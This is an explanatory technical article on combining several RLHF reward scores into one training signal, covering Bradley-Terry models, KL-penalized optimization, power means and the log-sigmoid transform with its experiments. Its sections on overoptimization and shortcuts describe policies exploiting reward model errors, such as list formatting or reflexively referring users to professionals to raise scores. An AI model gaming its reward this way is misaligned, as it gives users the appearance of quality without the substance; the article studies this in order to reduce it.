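# Combining language model reward scores with logarithms, concave functions and products

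## How several reward scores become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards responses that people prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements on pairs of responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a response to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

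A developer may want a language model's responses to be helpful, harmless and factually correct, and may train a separate reward model for each criterion. Each response then has several component scores, but the last step of training needs a single number. The formula that combines the scores into this number is called the aggregation rule, and the usual one is a weighted sum. The main weakness of a weighted sum is that a very high score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Researchers have proposed replacements that use logarithms, concave functions (functions that flatten as their input grows) and products. These replacements all aim to act like a logical AND, so that a response counts as good only if it is good on every criterion.

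### What a reward score measures

The standard reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), gives

> P(judge prefers i to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a language model, the items are two responses to the same prompt x, and a neural network computes the score r(x, y) of each response y. This network is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. If an annotator chose response y₁ over response y₂, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), which is large when the network ranks the pair in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a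 text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Solving the formula for the difference in scores gives r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P/(1 − P)), the log-odds that a judge prefers the first response. A difference of 0 means the judge has a 50% chance of preferring the first response, a difference of 2.2 means 90%, and a difference of 4.6 means 99%.

A single reward score can't be interpreted on its own. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the differences between the scores, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. The added amount can also vary by prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + C(x), for any function C of the prompt, leaves the Bradley-Terry model unchanged. A score of 3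 therefore doesn't mean "good", and it isn't comparable with a 3 on another prompt.

Adding the same constant to every score is harmless for a weighted sum, as the training formula below shows, but it can change which response wins when a rule multiplies scores. Suppose one response scores 4 on both of two criteria, and another scores 2 and 7. The products are 16 and 14, so the first response wins. If we add 3 to every score, the new scores fit the comparison data equally well, but the products become 49 and 50, so the second response wins. A non-linear rule therefore needs a zero point that doesn't come from the comparisons. One common choice is a reference reward, a prompt-specific score above which a response counts as good.

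The Bradley-Terry formula is also only a model of human judgement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four of its assumptions that are often violated in practice: preferences are transitive, a single number accounts for them, only the difference in scores matters, and judgements on separate pairs are independent. Training one reward model per criterion relaxes the single-number assumption for responses as a whole, but the assumption still applies within each criterion.

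### From a score to a trained model

Call the final number that training uses the utility, u(x, y). Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the trained one. The standard objective is to maximize

> average of u(x, y) over responses from π − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

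This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. For a given prompt, both terms are averages over responses from π, so they merge into one average of u − λ log(π/π₀). Dividing by −λ turns the task into minimizing the average of log(π/π₀) − u/λ, which is the logarithm of π divided by π₀ · exp(u/λ). Let Z(x) be the sum of π₀ · exp(u/λ) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes π₀ · exp(u/λ) into a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the ideal trained model is

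> π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(utility/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a response gains one unit of utility, its probability relative to other responses grows by a factor of about 2.7 when λ = 1 and about 7.4 when λ = 0.5. A constant added to the utility of every response to a prompt cancels against Z(x), so the arbitrary shift C(x) has no effect as long as the aggregation rule only adds. A real training run only approaches this solution, but the formula describes exactly how a chosen utility would change a model under perfect optimization.

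Best-of-k sampling has a similar effect without training the language model. The developer draws k responses from the starting model, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives its KL divergence from the starting model as log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 1.8 for k = 16. Only the order of the final scores matters, so taking the logarithm of a positive aggregate score doesn't affect which response is kept. Taking logarithms of the component scores before adding them can affect it.

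*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which trains the model itself. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and computes each one's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to every reward in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive factor that multiplies them all. If every response gets the same reward, as when the reward is a product of scores and each response has at least one score of zero, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal.

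The original GRPO loss includes a KL penalty, but some later recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), drop it. Without the penalty, the exponential solution no longer describes the policy that training moves toward. Even with the penalty, the solution is only a loose description, because dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards in effect gives every prompt its own λ.

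The KL penalty is used partly to preserve what the model learned earlier and partly because reward models make mistakes. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the measured reward while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimization that ends up hurting the true objective, and they tie it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also includes the milder case in which performance only levels off. The simplest mechanism is selection. If a measured score is true quality plus an error, searching hard for high scores partly selects for large errors. When there are several component scores, each has its own errors, and the aggregation rule determines how much a mistakenly high score raises the combined reward and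 how much a mistakenly low one reduces it.

### The weighted sum and compensation

The weighted sum sets u = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with one weight for each criterion. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common practice. Its appeal is that it is simple, takes little computation, and is unaffected by the per-prompt shift. It also trades one criterion for another at a constant rate. With equal weights, one unit of harmlessness is always worth one unit of helpfulness, however harmful or unhelpful the response already is.

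Wang and colleagues give an example of summing log-odds across two criteria, harmlessness and helpfulness. For each criterion, they consider the chance that a judge would prefer a response to a fixed reference response. A balanced response has a 90% chance on both. A lopsided response has a 99% chance on helpfulness but only a 45% chance on harmlessness, so on harmlessness the judge would pick the reference more often than not. For a developer who wants both properties, the balanced response is clearly better. But the odds are 9 and 9 for the balanced response, and 99 and 9/11 for the lopsided one. Both pairs multiply to 81, so the two sums of log-odds are equal, at about 4.39. Training on the unweighted sum would therefore leave the relative probability of the two responses unchanged from the starting model. This effect, in which a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on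 another, is compensation.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the problem. If harmlessness gets double weight, the balanced response now wins, but a response with the same 45% on harmlessness ties with it again once its helpfulness reaches about 99.9%. Log-odds have no upper limit, so for any positive weights, a high enough helpfulness score can offset the harm.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that linear aggregation lets many mildly positive scores hide one critically low score, and that it puts training effort into improving scores that are already satisfactory. Both problems arise because a weighted sum trades one score for another at a constant rate. Such trades are acceptable in some settings. If the two criteria are brevity and a friendly tone, for example, a developer may be happy to give up some of one for more of the other. The case against the weighted sum is strongest when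 a criterion has a minimum level below which the other scores should not count.

### Power means

A standard family of rules runs from full compensation to none. For positive scores s₁, …, sₙ, the power mean with exponent p is

> Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the power mean approaches the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ. As p goes to minus infinity, the power mean approaches the smallest score.

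The exponent p controls how the effect of a small improvement depends on a criterion's current score. A slight increase in sᵢ raises Mₚ in proportion to sᵢ^(p−1). At p = 1, the current score makes no difference. At p = 0, a small gain on a criterion at 0.1 raises Mₚ nine times as much as the same gain on a criterion at 0.9. As p approaches −∞, only the lowest score matters.

The table applies several rules to the two responses above and to a mediocre third response with a 70% chance on each criterion. Every row except the first uses the probabilities themselves as scores.

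| Rule | Balanced (90%, 90%) | Lopsided (45%, 99%) | Mediocre (70%, 70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1.69 |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The lopsided response beats the mediocre one under the arithmetic mean but loses to it under the geometric mean and in every row below that. The largest change, however, comes between the first two rows, before any scores are multiplied. Switching from log-odds to probabilities breaks the lopsided response's tie with the balanced one, because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from extreme helpfulness.

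The scale of the scores matters as much as the exponent. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar family of rules to combine different people's reward models, taking the logarithm of a power mean of exp(score). This too approaches the minimum score as the exponent goes to minus infinity. At exponent zero, the power mean is a geometric mean, and its logarithm is the plain average of the scores, because the logarithm of a product of exponentials is a sum. A high score can then make up for a low one, as in any weighted sum, so the effect of a geometric mean depends on which quantities it multiplies.

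With the geometric mean, a proportional gain in one score can still offset a proportional loss of any size in another. For example, halving one score and doubling another leaves the mean unchanged. No gain can offset a zero, though, because one zero makes the whole product zero. Only the minimum prevents such offsetting altogether, but it gives no credit for improving any score except the worst.

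An aggregation rule is additively separable if it has the form f₁(s₁) + … + fₙ(sₙ), where each function depends on only one score. The weighted sum and the sum of logarithms both have this form. A geometric mean does not, but its logarithm does, and taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. The minimum can't be rewritten as a separable rule that gives the same ranking. When a ranking comes from a separable rule, the rate at which helpfulness trades against harmlessness doesn't depend on how factual the response is. Park and colleagues include a version of this property among their axioms and call it "independence of unconcerned agents".

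Two rules that rank responses identically can still train different models under a KL penalty, because the size of the utility then matters as well as the order. Park and colleagues treat a rule and its increasing transformation as equivalent because both have the same optimal policy, but that reasoning applies when the policy simply picks the top response, not when there is a KL penalty. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and λ = 1. If the utility is the sum of log sᵢ, the ideal trained model multiplies each response's starting probability by s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ, so a response with a zero on any criterion gets probability zero. If the utility is the product itself, the multiplier is exp(s₁ · s₂ · … · sₙ). A response with a zero then has a multiplier of 1 and keeps some probability, while a perfect response has a multiplier of only about 2.7.

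When the utility is a sum, the trained model's probability for a response contains a product, with one factor exp(uᵢ/λ) for each criterion. Suppose λ = 1, each exp(uᵢ) is the probability that the response is good on criterion i, and the judgements on different criteria are independent. The product is then the probability that the response is good on all the criteria. The log-sigmoid transform is based on this idea.

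## The log-sigmoid transform and its derivation as a logical AND

Wang and colleagues derived a transform to apply to reward scores before training. They first stated what training should achieve, then worked out which utility would achieve it. For a single criterion this gives the log-sigmoid transform, and the same reasoning leads to adding the transformed scores when there are several criteria.

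### Training as conditioning on a good response

Let G be a yes-or-no variable, with G = 1 if a judge would call response y good for prompt x. Wang and colleagues take the goal of training to be a model that samples from the starting model's good responses. In other words, the target is π₀ conditioned on G = 1. Bayes' rule gives

> P(y | x, G = 1) = π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y) / P(G = 1 | x).

The denominator is the same for every response to the prompt, so conditioning multiplies each response's starting probability by its chance of being good. If two responses start out equally probable but have 80% and 20% chances of being good, the target model produces the first four times as often as the second.

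To control the strength of this effect, Wang and colleagues raise the chance to the power 1/λ:

> target(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/λ),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that depends only on the prompt". At λ = 1 this is plain conditioning. At λ = 0.5 the target squares the chance, which is the same as conditioning on the approval of two independent judges, and at λ = 0.1 it is the same as requiring ten.

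The ideal trained model has probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(u/λ). This matches the target if exp(u/λ) = P(G = 1 | x, y)^(1/λ), and taking logarithms gives

> u(x, y) = log P(G = 1 | x, y).

So the utility should be the log-probability that the response is good.

The link between KL penalties and conditioning was known before the transform. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Its appendix uses rewards that are never positive, so that exp(reward) can be a probability. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is non-offensive, ideal training at λ = 1 gives the starting model's distribution conditioned on the text being non-offensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for any penalty weight and for an agent's whole sequence of states.

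Korbak and colleagues also discuss the hard requirement that a dialogue system never curse. The target distribution then gives zero probability to texts with curses and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same. The log-sigmoid transform is a softer version of this filter because it uses the probability that a text is good instead of a yes or no.

### From comparisons to a chance of being good

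The next step is to get P(G = 1 | x, y) from a reward model. This would be easy if annotators labelled individual responses as good or not good. A model trained on those labels with the usual classification loss learns a score r equal to the log-odds that the response is good. That probability is then σ(r), and the utility is log σ(r).

Comparison data don't allow this directly, because a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero point. Wang and colleagues supply one by choosing a reference response for each prompt, y_ref(x), and calling a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. For example, a response could count as harmless if the judge would prefer it, on harmlessness, to a canned refusal. Write r_ref(x) for the score of the reference response. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance of being good as σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), and its logarithm is the log-sigmoid transform:

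> u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The steps above prove Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1. By this theorem, the transform produces the target distribution if good means "preferred to the reference", the Bradley-Terry model holds, and training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

The Bradley-Terry condition matters because annotators may never have compared a given response with the reference, in which case the formula infers the result from other comparisons. If judges prefer response A to response B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to the reference at 3 to 1, the formula implies that they prefer A to the reference at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If real judges would prefer A only 60% of the time, the transform uses the wrong probability. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that preference probabilities have a Bradley-Terry form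 exactly when they could have come from a process that, for each prompt, draws the winning and losing responses independently from two fixed distributions. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers.

### What the transform does to a single score

The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a small gain in score raises the utility in proportion to the chance that the response is not yet good. The table shows values for a response as its score rises from well below the reference to well above it.

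| Score minus reference | Chance of being good | Transformed utility | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| −2.2 | 10% | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2.2 | 90% | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4.6 | 99% | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | −0.001 | 0.001 |

The utility rises with the raw score at a slope close to 1 when the score is well below the reference, and levels off just under zero when the score is well above it. This leveling off also limits how much an inflated score can raise the utility. The transition is smooth through the reference, where a response has an even chance of being good.

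Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses that a judge would prefer to the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose λ = 1. Training on the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by the ratio of their odds of being preferred, which is 999/99, or about 10. With the transform, the factor is the ratio of the preference probabilities, 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, the tenfold change from the raw score is based on a difference that a person would barely notice and that Wang and colleagues doubt a learned reward model can reliably detect.

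When the probabilities are low, the two utilities give nearly the same result. Moving from a 1% chance to a 10% chance multiplies relative probability by 11 under the raw score and by 10 under the transform.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of raw scores. Standard RLHF in effect maximizes the log-odds of winning a comparison, so small gains near certainty count as much as large gains around 50%. In the example above, going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as going from 50% to 91%. If judges always prefer one response to another, the difference in scores is infinite, and the ideal model never produces the losing response, no matter how strong the KL penalty is. A few annotations that happen to agree can create this situation.

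Their remedy is to use the probability of winning as the utility, which is bounded on both sides, whereas the log-sigmoid transform is bounded only above. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also use a bounded utility, σ(r − r_ref), without the logarithm. This utility flattens both above and below the reference, while the log-sigmoid flattens only above it. For a response with a 1% chance of being good, the slope of σ(r − r_ref) is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the log-sigmoid. The logarithm therefore keeps a strong incentive to improve very bad responses. The conditioning argument also depends on the logarithm, because at λ = 1 the exponential in the ideal solution turns log P back into P.

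The argument for flattening high rewards depends on accepting a yes-or-no goal. Once a response is almost certain to beat the reference, improving it further barely raises the transformed reward. This suits a criterion like harmlessness, where a response can be good enough, but it suits depth of explanation less well unless the developer sets the reference high.

### Choosing the reference

The reference has to depend on the prompt because the reward model's zero point varies with the prompt. Subtracting r_ref(x) removes the arbitrary shift C(x), which appears in both scores, while subtracting the same constant for every prompt would leave C(x) in place.

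For example, suppose a reward model scores one response 2 points above another, and the developer uses a constant reference of 0. If the scores are 6 and 8, the transform treats both responses as almost certainly good, and training at λ = 1 favours the better one by a factor of only 1.002. If the scores are −8 and −6, the transform is almost linear and the factor is about 7.4, the same as for the raw score. The comparison data fit both pairs of scores equally well, so the strength of training on this prompt would depend on an arbitrary offset in the fitted reward model. With a reference halfway between the two responses' scores, the factor is about 2.7 in both cases.

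Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than using the untransformed score. Fu and colleagues give a second reason for subtracting a prompt-specific reference. Their references are scores of responses from the starting model, so early in training most scores are close to their references, and the differences fall near zero, where a sigmoid is steepest. In their tests of sigmoid-like utilities, versions with the subtraction won more comparisons against the starting model than versions without it, and one reference response per prompt was enough for good results. This reason applies less to the log-sigmoid, which is steepest far below the reference.

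Wang and colleagues say the reference should represent a good response, be achievable for the model, and be at a level where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. If the reference is too low, the utility levels off while responses are still poor. If it is too high, nearly every response falls on the linear part and the transform has almost no effect.

When they trained on harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as references. A canned refusal is a poor standard of helpfulness, so for helpfulness they used the starting model's own responses. They sampled 64 responses per prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores. To estimate the reference for any prompt, they trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and assumed that the scores are normally distributed. The reference is then the predicted mean plus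 a fixed multiple of the predicted standard deviation, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile. The transform uses only this number, so no actual response needs to have that score.

A percentile is a relative standard, so if most of the starting model's responses to a dangerous request are harmful, the median response is harmful too, and a slightly less harmful one counts as more likely good than not. Using a canned refusal as the reference point avoids this problem, because its harmlessness doesn't depend on what the starting model usually produces. However, Wang and colleagues used percentiles for both criteria when they combined them. In those experiments, a response is "good on every criterion" if it beats a certain share of the starting model's responses on each, which is a weaker standard than being acceptable in absolute terms.

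### Adding the criteria

For n criteria, let Gᵢ = 1 if the response is good on criterion i, and let G_AND = 1 only if every Gᵢ is 1. The argument for a single criterion then applies with G_AND in place of G, so the utility should be log P(G_AND = 1 | x, y).

Separate reward models can't supply this probability. Each one gives the chance that the response is good on its own criterion, but the chance that it is good on all of them also depends on how the judgements go together. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each criterion is independent of the judgements on the others. Under this assumption the joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

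> u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r_ref,1) + … + log σ(rₙ − r_ref,n).

This is their Theorem 2. It needs the Bradley-Terry model to hold for every criterion, as well as the independence assumption.

The raw sum is the same for the balanced and lopsided responses, but the rule scores the balanced one higher. The balanced response's chances multiply to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 and the lopsided response's to 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.4455, so at λ = 1 training favours the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1.

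In practice, Wang and colleagues used KL weights much smaller than 1, equivalent to λ between about 0.014 and 0.11 for the combined transformed reward. At λ = 0.1, ideal training raises the ratio of 1.8 to its tenth power, which favours the balanced response by about 400 to 1.

The transform still allows compensation when a response is far below the reference on both criteria, because both terms are then nearly linear and their sum behaves like a sum of raw scores. For example, a response with chances of 1% and 1% ties with one at 0.1% and 10%, because both products are 0.0001. The transform limits compensation where the curve is flat, because raising the score on a criterion that is already satisfied adds little to the sum.

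### Reference levels in place of weights

The sum in Theorem 2 has no weights. Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for them and adjust the reference levels instead. Lowering the reference for one criterion makes its term level off sooner, so training concentrates on the others. The table shows how raising a reference changes the comparison between the balanced and lopsided responses at λ = 1. Each product is the chance on helpfulness times the chance on harmlessness.

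| Change in reference | Balanced | Lopsided | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45 | Balanced, 1.8 to 1 |
| Harmlessness raised by 2.2 | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.99 × 0.083 = 0.083 | Balanced, 5.5 to 1 |
| Helpfulness raised by 2.2 | 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 | 0.92 × 0.45 = 0.41 | Balanced, 1.1 to 1 |
| Helpfulness raised by 4.6 | 0.083 × 0.90 = 0.075 | 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 | Lopsided, 3 to 1 |

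These changes can reverse the ranking under the transform, but they would not affect it under a raw sum. In the last row, the standard for helpfulness is so high that the balanced response almost certainly fails it, and the lopsided response becomes more likely to pass both tests. The meaning of "good on every criterion" therefore depends on the references the developer chooses.

A reference sets the score above which further improvement on a criterion counts for little, unlike a weight, which applies the same trade-off between criteria at every score. Choosing the reference still takes some tuning. Wang and colleagues put both references at the median of the starting model's scores in their best-of-k experiments, where equal weights had worked best for the raw sum. For reinforcement learning, the best raw sum had given helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference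 to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not optimal.

In this framework, a weight can be interpreted as the number of independent judges who must approve a response. Doubling the weight on the harmlessness term squares the probability that the response is harmless, which is the same as requiring two independent harmlessness judges to approve it. A developer could use both tools, setting the standards with references and the number of judges with weights.

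### When judgements are correlated

The independence assumption means that, for a fixed prompt and response, learning the judgement on helpfulness would not change the expected judgement on harmlessness. Helpful responses can still be more harmful on average than unhelpful ones.

Whether independence is plausible depends on what makes the judgements uncertain. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' definition of a preference probability, the uncertainty comes from choosing at random whom to ask. If a different, randomly chosen person judges each criterion, the judgements are independent, but the product is then the chance that one person finds the response helpful and another finds it harmless. If the developer wants the same person to find the response both helpful and harmless, the judgements may well be correlated.

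A response about medication doses might contain an error that 30% of annotators notice. Those annotators would judge the response unhelpful and harmful, while the other 70% would judge it helpful and harmless. Accurate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness would each give the response a 70% chance of being good on their criterion. They would give the same two figures for a response that 30% of annotators find unhelpful and a different 30% find harmful.

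| Who objects | Both good | Only helpful | Only harmless | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30% on both criteria | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| An independent 30% on each | 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% |
| A different 30% on each | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The log-sigmoid sum corresponds to 49% in all three cases, which is 21 percentage points too low in the first and 9 too high in the last.

An error like this changes the ideal trained model only if it affects some responses to a prompt more than others. If the product understated every response's chance by the same factor, the factor would cancel. But the correlation between the criteria can differ between responses. Compare the medication response, whose true chance of being good on both criteria is 70%, with a second response that 20% of annotators find unhelpful and a different 20% find harmful. The second response has an 80% chance on each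 criterion but only a 60% chance on both. The product is 0.49 for the first response and 0.64 for the second, so the log-sigmoid sum favours the second, although the first is more likely to be good on both. At λ = 0.1, ideal training would favour the second response by about 14 to 1, whereas training on the true probabilities would favour the first by almost 5 to 1.

If a response has chances p₁ and p₂ of meeting two criteria, its true chance of meeting both is at most the smaller of the two, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. In Wang and colleagues' example, this chance is between 80% and 90% for the balanced response and between 44% and 45% for the lopsided one, so the balanced response is more likely to meet both under any correlation. The range is widest when p₁ and p₂ are both 50%, where the product is 25% but the true value can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A median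 reference puts the starting model's typical response at exactly 50% on each criterion.

More criteria make the problem worse. With ten criteria at 90% each, the product is about 35%, but the true chance of passing them all can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. This error often comes from overlapping criteria. If "factual" and "accurate" reward models always agree, the product squares a single judgement. When there are no other criteria, this has the same effect as halving λ, and the developer can correct it by doubling λ. When there is also a harmlessness criterion, accuracy gets twice its intended weight.

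Two judgements can also be correlated because the scorer is uncertain about a fact that affects both. *DuaShepherd* (2025) multiplies two scores for partial solutions to mathematics problems: the probability that the steps so far are correct, and the solution's potential to reach the right answer. The paper justifies the product by the chain rule of probability and by calling the two measures orthogonal. The chain rule gives P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A), which equals P(A) · P(B) if A and B are independent. But a wrong step should make a wrong final answer more likely, so independence is doubtful when the scorer is unsure whether a step is correct.

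*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models this kind of dependence for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model scores one by one. Some criteria make sense only if others hold. For example, credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong. The paper's method, GEAR, treats each criterion as a yes-or-no event and links it to its prerequisites. When a prerequisite fails, the dependent criterion keeps only a fraction of its probability, by default 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. If the facts are a strong prerequisite with a 50% chance of being right, and the judge gives the use of evidence a score of 0.9, the adjusted probability for evidence is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54.

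GEAR then takes a weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities. A logical AND requires the joint probability, but a weighted sum requires only the probability of each event, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the events are correlated. Across three benchmarks, GEAR-trained versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.6, compared with 66.4 for a plain weighted sum of the judge's scores. This suggests that modelling dependence between criteria can help, but the experiment didn't include a product rule, so it doesn't measure how much the independence assumption worsens the results of the log-sigmoid sum.

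A developer could avoid the assumption by asking annotators directly whether a response beats the reference on every criterion. A classifier trained on those answers would estimate P(G_AND = 1 | x, y) without multiplying per-criterion probabilities. But the developer would need new labels each time they added a criterion or changed a reference, whereas the log-sigmoid sum can reuse existing reward models.

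## What the log-sigmoid experiments found

In a 2024 ICML paper, Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid transform on small language models. They trained models for helpfulness alone, harmlessness alone and both together, and the transform did better than raw reward scores in all three cases. It is harder to tell how much of its advantage comes from acting as a logical AND and how much from limiting the damage of reward model errors.

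### The training setup

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, which contain about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons respectively. Each comparison consists of the start of a conversation with an assistant, two possible replies, and a label showing which reply the annotator preferred. The researchers fit reward models on half of the training data and used the other half for reinforcement learning.

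Each criterion had its own reward model, based on Google's T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. Fine-tuning it on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data produced π₀, the starting model in every experiment.

The researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. For each reward, they repeated the training with six to fourteen values of λ, and each run lasted 20,000 steps.

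These repeats matter because the same λ lets the model change by different amounts under different utilities. Because the log-sigmoid levels off above the reference, the transformed reward needs a smaller λ to reach the same KL divergence. For helpfulness, λ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed one. Wang and colleagues compared models at similar KL divergences, so the transformed reward couldn't do better just because it changed the model less.

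### Two evaluators

The reward model used in training is unreliable for evaluating the trained model, because training may have exploited its errors. Wang and colleagues therefore used two other evaluators.

One evaluation used a larger reward model, T5-XXL, trained on the same preference data. A trained model's response won on helpfulness if its T5-XXL score was above the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. For harmlessness, the threshold was the 95th percentile. The researchers chose these high thresholds to make differences between methods visible, and they report consistent results at other percentiles.

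Reinforcement learning never optimized the T5-XXL score, so T5-XXL can reveal errors specific to T5-base. If a strange phrase raises the T5-base score because the small model fitted the data badly, the T5-XXL score may not rise. But errors in the data affect both models. If annotators tended to prefer confident answers, even wrong ones, both reward models could learn to reward confidence, and their agreement would be weak evidence of quality.

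The other evaluator was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which Wang and colleagues prompted to choose between a response from the trained model and one from the starting model. Language models can favour a response because of its position, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders, sampled eight answers per order and took the majority. They didn't train this evaluator on Anthropic's comparisons, so it can disagree with a preference that both T5 models learned. However, it belongs to the same family as the trained model and may share some of its mistakes. It also applies an easier standard, because the trained model only has to beat a random response from the starting model. Neither evaluator can replace human judgement, and the paper reports no human evaluation of the trained models.

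### One criterion at a time

With a single criterion, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward for both helpfulness and harmlessness, under both evaluators and at every KL divergence tested. Wang and colleagues plot the win rates as curves without stating the values, so the exact size of the improvement is unclear.

They also compared the distributions of T5-base scores, using pairs of models with similar KL divergences (about 18 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness). The transformed reward produced a narrower distribution, with fewer very low and very high scores. The drop in very low scores suggests that training improved responses to more of the prompts on which the starting model did badly. They use the term "underfitting" for cases where the average reward rises but responses to some prompts barely improve.

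The drop in very high scores is weaker evidence, because the log-sigmoid gives almost no extra credit for them. Training on it should produce fewer of them whether or not those scores are mistaken. For a more informative check, Wang and colleagues grouped responses by T5-base score and looked at the T5-XXL scores within each group. If training exploits errors specific to T5-base, T5-XXL scores should fall behind as T5-base scores rise. They found less of this overoptimization with the transformed reward, most clearly among high-scoring responses.

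A third comparison covered shortcuts, which are patterns that raise the reward without a matching improvement in the response. The shortcut for helpfulness was formatting answers as lists, and the one for harmlessness was telling the user to consult a professional. Models trained on raw rewards used both shortcuts, and the transform substantially reduced their use.

This comparison is a useful complement to the win rates because it doesn't depend on either evaluator. But Wang and colleagues identified the harmlessness shortcut by studying a model trained on the raw reward, at a KL divergence of about 14. They grouped its responses by topic, found one dominant topic, and picked out profession-related words, such as "therapist", "doctor", "lawyer" and "police", from that topic's 50 most frequent words. They then counted responses containing these words. A model trained on the transformed reward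 could have developed a different shortcut, which this search would have missed. The count also includes responses where sending someone to a doctor is good advice.

### Both criteria together

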